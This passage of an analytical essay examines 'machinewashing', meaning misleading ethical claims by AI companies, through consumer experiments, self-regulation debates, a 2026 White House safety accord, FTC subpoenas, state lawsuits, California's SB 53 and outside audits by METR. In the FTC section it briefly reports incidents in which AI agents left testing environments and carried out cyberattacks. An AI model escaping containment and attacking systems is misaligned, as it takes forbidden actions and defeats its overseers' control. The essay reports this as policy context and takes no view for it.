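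Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing the product. Moreno and Aaronson (2025), in *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, compared the responsible AI principles that companies promote with evidence from their websites, technical documents and direct evaluations of four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok), and found significant gaps. But testing works only for principles that affect how a chatbot behaves, and can't show, for example, how a company guards its model weights.

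### How people react to a false claim

Even a proven falsehood may do a company little harm. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company. Each participant read one of four versions of the story, in which the insurer claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In the story, the participant later fell ill, received less cover than expected, and learned whether the insurer had in fact used AI to calculate the cover. Participants rated their attitude to the company from 1 to 7.

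| | Insurer used AI | Insurer did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to use AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| Claimed not to use AI | 2.12 | 3.39 |

Participants judged the insurer more harshly when it falsely denied using AI than when it honestly denied it. The difference was large, at 1.27 points, or nearly one standard deviation. Falsely claiming to use AI made no significant difference compared with honestly claiming to use it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people have come to expect companies to exaggerate their use of AI, but see hiding it as a betrayal.

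Participants may instead have disliked both being lied to and having AI calculate their cover, an explanation Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla don't test. Call the first penalty D and the second A. The false denial involves both penalties and the honest denial neither, so the gap between them is D + A = 1.27. The false boast involves only the lie, and the honest claim to use AI involves only the AI, so the gap between them is D − A = 0.05. This gives D = 0.66 and A = 0.61. On this reading, people punished both lies equally, and the boast looked harmless only because the insurer turned out not to use the AI they disliked. The results held after controlling for participants' general attitude to AI, but someone can like AI in general and still not want it to decide their health insurance.

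The experiment tested claims about AI use, so it is only indirect evidence about ethical claims. Because participants were told the truth, it measured how people react to an exposed lie, not whether they can spot one. Its results therefore help estimate the loss after exposure in the earlier calculation of when a false claim is worth making, but not the chance of exposure.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the scale that Seele and Schultz proposed for perceived machinewashing, or an experiment that measures it directly. The nearest work is on related subjects. *Measuring greenwashing* presents a scale for environmental misrepresentation, including selective disclosure and symbolic action. *Consumer‐Perceived Responsible Innovation* offers a scale for how responsible people think an innovation is, but a low score wouldn't mean they felt misled. Strunk, Nissen and colleagues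 (2026), in *Towards Conceptualizing AI Washing*, interviewed consumers about AI washing, which they describe as underexplored. There is therefore little direct evidence of how common perceived machinewashing is or how it affects trust.

### Is washing rare?

Pope and Wæraas (2016), in *CSR-Washing Is Rare*, argue that critics accuse companies far too readily. They define CSR-washing as the *successful* use of a false claim about corporate social responsibility (CSR) to improve a company's competitive standing. This requires five conditions to hold together: consumers want responsible companies and buy from them; the company advertises its good works and consumers notice; the company does not do what it advertises; consumers fail to check; and consumers believe the claim.

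Pope and Wæraas reviewed the evidence for each condition and found much of it weak or mixed. In one survey they cite, 72% of consumers would not pay more than 10% extra for responsible products. In another result, only 11% recalled hearing from any company about its social responsibility in the past year. Even if each of the five conditions held 70% of the time, and independently of the others, all five would hold only about 17% of the time. (These figures are an illustration and don't come from Pope and Wæraas.)

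But the conditions are probably not independent, because a company that wants to mislead people can choose a claim that its customers care about and can't check. Pope and Wæraas also focus mostly on consumers, while AI companies often address their ethical claims to regulators, investors and potential employees. A claim can influence these audiences even if they buy nothing, as when a legislator drops a bill because the industry seems to be behaving well.

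Their definition excludes failed attempts, which Seele and Schultz's would include, and they find that decoupling is very common. So their conclusion could be true even if many companies say one thing and do another, as long as few benefit from it among consumers. It gives good reason to doubt that machinewashing usually works, but much less reason to doubt that companies try it.

Their evidence on checking claims is also less reassuring for AI. They point to a growing number of ratings, watchdogs and competitors that expose false claims, but find that few consumers use this information. For AI systems that companies run internally, there is often less information to use.

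### Promises that a company hasn't kept yet

Another argument against quick accusations is that companies need to be able to state ideals before they meet them, a practice researchers call aspirational talk. A public ideal can commit a company to improve, because employees and critics can quote it back to the managers who announced it. If critics treat every unmet ideal as a deception, cautious companies may stop publishing ideals, leaving the public with less to hold them to. This is a practical version of Bietti's worry that attacks on ethics washing can damage ethics itself.

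The White House commitments partly support this argument. They gave Wang and colleagues an agreed text against which to score 16 companies. But a standard only helps if someone checks whether companies meet it and the companies respond. The researchers praise Anthropic for publishing a page that lists its commitments and the actions it has taken on each, but they note that the page doesn't establish that Anthropic has met them.

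Environmental programmes provide better evidence on whether promises lead to improvement. According to the studies that Pope and Wæraas review, companies that joined Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry, did not reduce their pollution more than other companies did. Companies that adopted ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires outside certification, improved more than those that hadn't. This suggests that a promise alone is not enough, but it doesn't prove that outside checks made the difference, because certification may have attracted companies that already planned to improve.

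Critics can fairly judge aspirational claims about AI by whether the company makes progress. The hiring company could say that it *aims* to review every product by the end of next year, and publish the number reviewed each quarter. Nobody could reasonably call that claim misleading while the number was rising. If the number stayed at ten out of forty and the company kept advertising its ambition without explaining the delay, critics would have good evidence of decoupling, and each new advertisement would make the company seem less sincere.

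## What does machinewashing imply for self-regulation by AI companies?

Critics who accuse AI companies of machinewashing usually want binding government rules as well as honest publicity. They treat misleading ethical claims as evidence against self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules.

They argue that uncertain law lets companies make large ethical claims at little risk. Companies make many of these claims in soft law, meaning principles, codes and pledges that carry no legal penalty. Legislators and voters see the principles and conclude that binding rules are unnecessary. The same companies also lobby against such rules, and regulation comes late or not at all.

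In the 2018 chapter, Wagner blames governments as well as companies for this, because ethics is also the easier option for a government that can't or won't regulate. In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler warned that companies were shaping the research that future rules would depend on, and pointed to a US National Science Foundation programme on fairness in AI that Amazon was helping to fund.

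Rodrigo Ochigame made the most direct accusation in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley campaign to avoid enforceable restrictions. Ochigame had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers had warned of machinewashing about a year earlier. In Ochigame's account, technology companies can accept voluntary ethics and moderate laws that require technical adjustments but barely affect profits, but they oppose laws that restrict or ban a technology. Because this is an insider's view of one laboratory, it is better evidence about some funders and academics than about the whole industry's plans.

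Seele and Schultz connect these criticisms to earlier management research by den Hond, Rehbein and colleagues. *Playing on Two Chessboards* (2014) describes firms as engaging in both social responsibility, which includes self-regulation, and corporate political activity, meaning efforts to shape law and policy. The effect on a firm's reputation depends on whether the two are consistent. A company that pledges to test its facial recognition software for bias is consistent if it also lobbies for a law requiring such tests. If it lobbies against the law, it risks embarrassment when somebody compares its pledge with its lobbying.

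A company can favour testing and still oppose a particular testing bill because it thinks the bill is badly drafted, so its opposition doesn't prove deceit. Seele and Schultz suggest studying how spending on lobbying relates to spending on ethics programmes. Because companies can also lobby in support of rules, a researcher would need to know the company's position on each bill as well as how much it spent.

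### How much of the argument depends on deceit?

| Step | Does it depend on deceit? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The law is uncertain | No | The state of the law |
| Companies publish soft law at little legal risk | No | The codes, and the lack of penalties |
| People conclude that binding rules are unnecessary | Only if false claims persuaded them | What legislators believed, and why |
| The same companies lobby against binding rules | Only if they hide the lobbying or lie in it | Lobbying records for each bill |
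| Regulation is delayed | No | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise |

Voluntary codes could delay needed regulation even if the companies adopting them were sincere. Suppose every company with a code of ethics follows it, legislators become less concerned as a result, and a company that never adopted a code then releases a dangerous product. The case for a binding rule would be as strong as if every company had lied. This argument for regulation therefore doesn't depend on the concept of machinewashing, at least as Seele and Schultz define it, because their definition includes intent.

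Deceit also weakens the industry's best reply, that the public should judge companies by their record, because most of what outsiders know about that record comes from the companies. It affects which law would help, too. A ban on misleading statements addresses deceit, but a company can comply by saying less, without changing what it does. If the problem is that companies honestly promise too little, only rules about what they do will fix it.

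The claim about delay is the hardest to support, since nobody can observe how quickly a legislature would have acted without the soft law. In the European Union, the order of events even suggests that soft law sped up legislation. The guidelines that Metzinger criticised came out in 2019, and the EU adopted a binding AI Act in 2024 with a preamble that cites them. Perhaps the Act would have come sooner without the guidelines, but they didn't prevent it.

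### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a harder test of self-regulation. President Trump, whose new name for AI is "super intelligence", and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. All except xAI had signed the 2023 White House commitments that Wang and colleagues scored.

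The accord covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. These include checks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and measures to stop models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
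- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

These promises are more specific than most ethical principles, and an outsider could check whether a company has appointed an auditor or set up the committee. But the accord has no timeline (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*, 2026), so a company can put off appointing an auditor indefinitely without breaking its word. The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and Mascellino's account mentions no duty to publish the reports.

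The signatories defended the accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it was "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also called it "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that safety and innovation don't conflict, because companies earn trust through safety. The accord also has the advantage of speed, since few laws are proposed and signed in about a week. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

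Basu was less impressed, and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Older criticisms also apply. Benkler objected to industry writing the rules for AI, and here Zuckerberg circulated the draft while Huang gathered support for it, though two of Politico's sources said that officials also helped with the text. Wagner wanted outsiders to help make ethical commitments, but accounts of the drafting mention only executives and officials. Voluntary rules also bind only the companies that accept them. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the accord, but neither company signed it.

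None of this shows that the signatories meant to mislead anyone. They promised controls, and two months later it was too early to say much about whether they had kept that promise. But the accord fits the beginning of the critics' argument, since the law was unsettled and the companies faced no penalty for what they said. It is also a single move on both of den Hond and colleagues' chessboards, because the companies made a pledge about their own conduct by negotiating with the politicians who could regulate them.

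This case fits less well with the critics' next claim, that soft law persuades politicians they needn't regulate, because Trump was already resisting new safety rules before the accord. He may have wanted the companies to police themselves and welcomed a document that said they would. If so, the accord helped him justify a decision he had already made, which is closer to Wagner's complaint about governments than to the idea that companies fool them.

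### Does existing law already cover false claims?

The day after the accord was signed, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating the risks that AI companies' technology poses to consumers. CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) that the investigation had begun in the summer, so the accord didn't prompt it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents left testing environments and carried out cyberattacks.

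On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and planned to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but wouldn't discuss them further. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no statement from Anthropic in the press reports.

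Marketing materials are an obvious place to look for misleading ethical claims, but the reports describe the focus as possible violations of consumer protection law, which covers unfair conduct as well as deception, and don't identify ethical claims as the target. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and the FTC doesn't seem to have announced any findings by early December 2026.

The FTC's legal test for deception would suit many cases that critics call machinewashing. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove intent. But because the test protects consumers, it is a poor fit for promises aimed mainly at lawmakers.

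By the day of the subpoenas, eight states had gone further than the FTC and sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of the allegations concern harm from the product, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm. But the states also make an allegation close to machinewashing, that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

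OpenAI replied to the states' lawsuit that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, and that outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A spokesperson added that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". All the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, but the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

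No court has ruled on these claims. The testing claim may depend on the meaning of "adequate", since OpenAI could have tested ChatGPT extensively and still missed serious dangers. It would be much easier for the states to prove if they could show that OpenAI described a particular test it never ran.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

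SB 53 comes close to combining the three tests for a misleading claim. It prohibits false statements but allows for honest mistakes. It also penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, so decoupling breaks the law even if nobody meant to deceive. Because the law protects employees who report serious dangers, it may also bring out internal evidence that outsiders usually lack.

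Its scope is narrow, however. "Catastrophic" means roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not penalize a company for lying about the fairness of its hiring software.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and the fine is less than a ten-thousandth of one per cent of that. Even if exposure were certain, the fine alone would deter only claims worth less than $1 million to the company. Any real deterrent would have to come from repeated violations or bad publicity. Consumer protection suits can cost far more. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers and social media, although that case concerned harm to children, not a company's claims about its ethics.

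### When a company asks for regulation

Some leaders of AI companies have asked for binding rules, though the critics assume that the companies resist them. In November 2026, less than two months after signing the accord, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation for companies like Anthropic. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

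David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. A leading company might welcome expensive safety requirements because smaller rivals couldn't afford them. Sacks had earlier praised the accord's signatories for "accepting responsibility" for safety. So a government adviser defended voluntary commitments while the head of a company asked for legislation, which is nearly the reverse of what the critics describe.

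Ochigame's account is consistent with some of this, since it allows for companies that support moderate regulation. But a government power to stop a training run is hard to call moderate. Anthropic could lose a product even if it spent more on compliance.

The accusation could also become impossible to answer. If critics treat opposing regulation as proof that a company's ethics is a front, and supporting regulation as proof that it wants to capture the regulator, then nothing the company does could count in its favour. Sacks's charge needs separate evidence, such as evidence that the proposed duties would burden small competitors more than Anthropic.

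Claims that a company is sincere also need evidence. A company risks little by calling for a law that has no prospect of passing, and it can praise regulation in general while its lobbyists work on the details of each bill. Anthropic's position on specific bills, especially on clauses that would hurt it, will be better evidence of its sincerity than an essay. For now, Amodei's proposal is consistent with his description of the accord as a start, and it is a good reason not to treat "the AI industry" as a single player with one strategy.

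### Who should check?

Seele and Schultz suggest several remedies for machinewashing. They say companies could voluntarily publish their algorithms' code, but doubt that many would expose their business models this way. A state body could assess algorithms, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Independent auditors could verify companies' claims, either as private firms or with powers that a regulator delegates to them. Above all, governments could make companies disclose information about their algorithms and their handling of users' data.

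Publishing code is probably the least useful of these for today's large models. Their behaviour depends mostly on their weights, and even someone who has the weights can't tell whether a model is safe just by inspecting them. Outsiders would learn more from test results, incident records and lists of products that a safety team blocked. A disclosure law could require all three without requiring any code.

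Disclosure and audits leave people better informed, but neither limits what a company may do. In aviation, by contrast, an authority can stop an aircraft from carrying passengers by refusing to certify it. An equivalent body for AI would need a standard to apply. Experts might agree fairly soon on a standard for model security, but not on one for fairness.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced access for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. This arrangement most closely resembles Seele and Schultz's independent audit and the outside evaluator in the White House accord. It partly answers the complaint that AI lacks watchdogs, but METR relies on Anthropic to grant access that an auditor with delegated powers could demand. What METR can establish will depend on whether it can see internal records as well as test models, whether it can publish criticism without Anthropic's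 approval, and whether Anthropic can end the arrangement after a bad report. Biddle and colleagues ask similar questions about a company's own ethics office.

Evaluators may also need some scrutiny. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the federal investigation includes METR. That isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and a regulator investigating AI companies would naturally want to talk to the people who test their models. But if the public is to rely on METR's word in place of Anthropic's, it will want to know who pays METR, what METR saw and what it agreed not to say.
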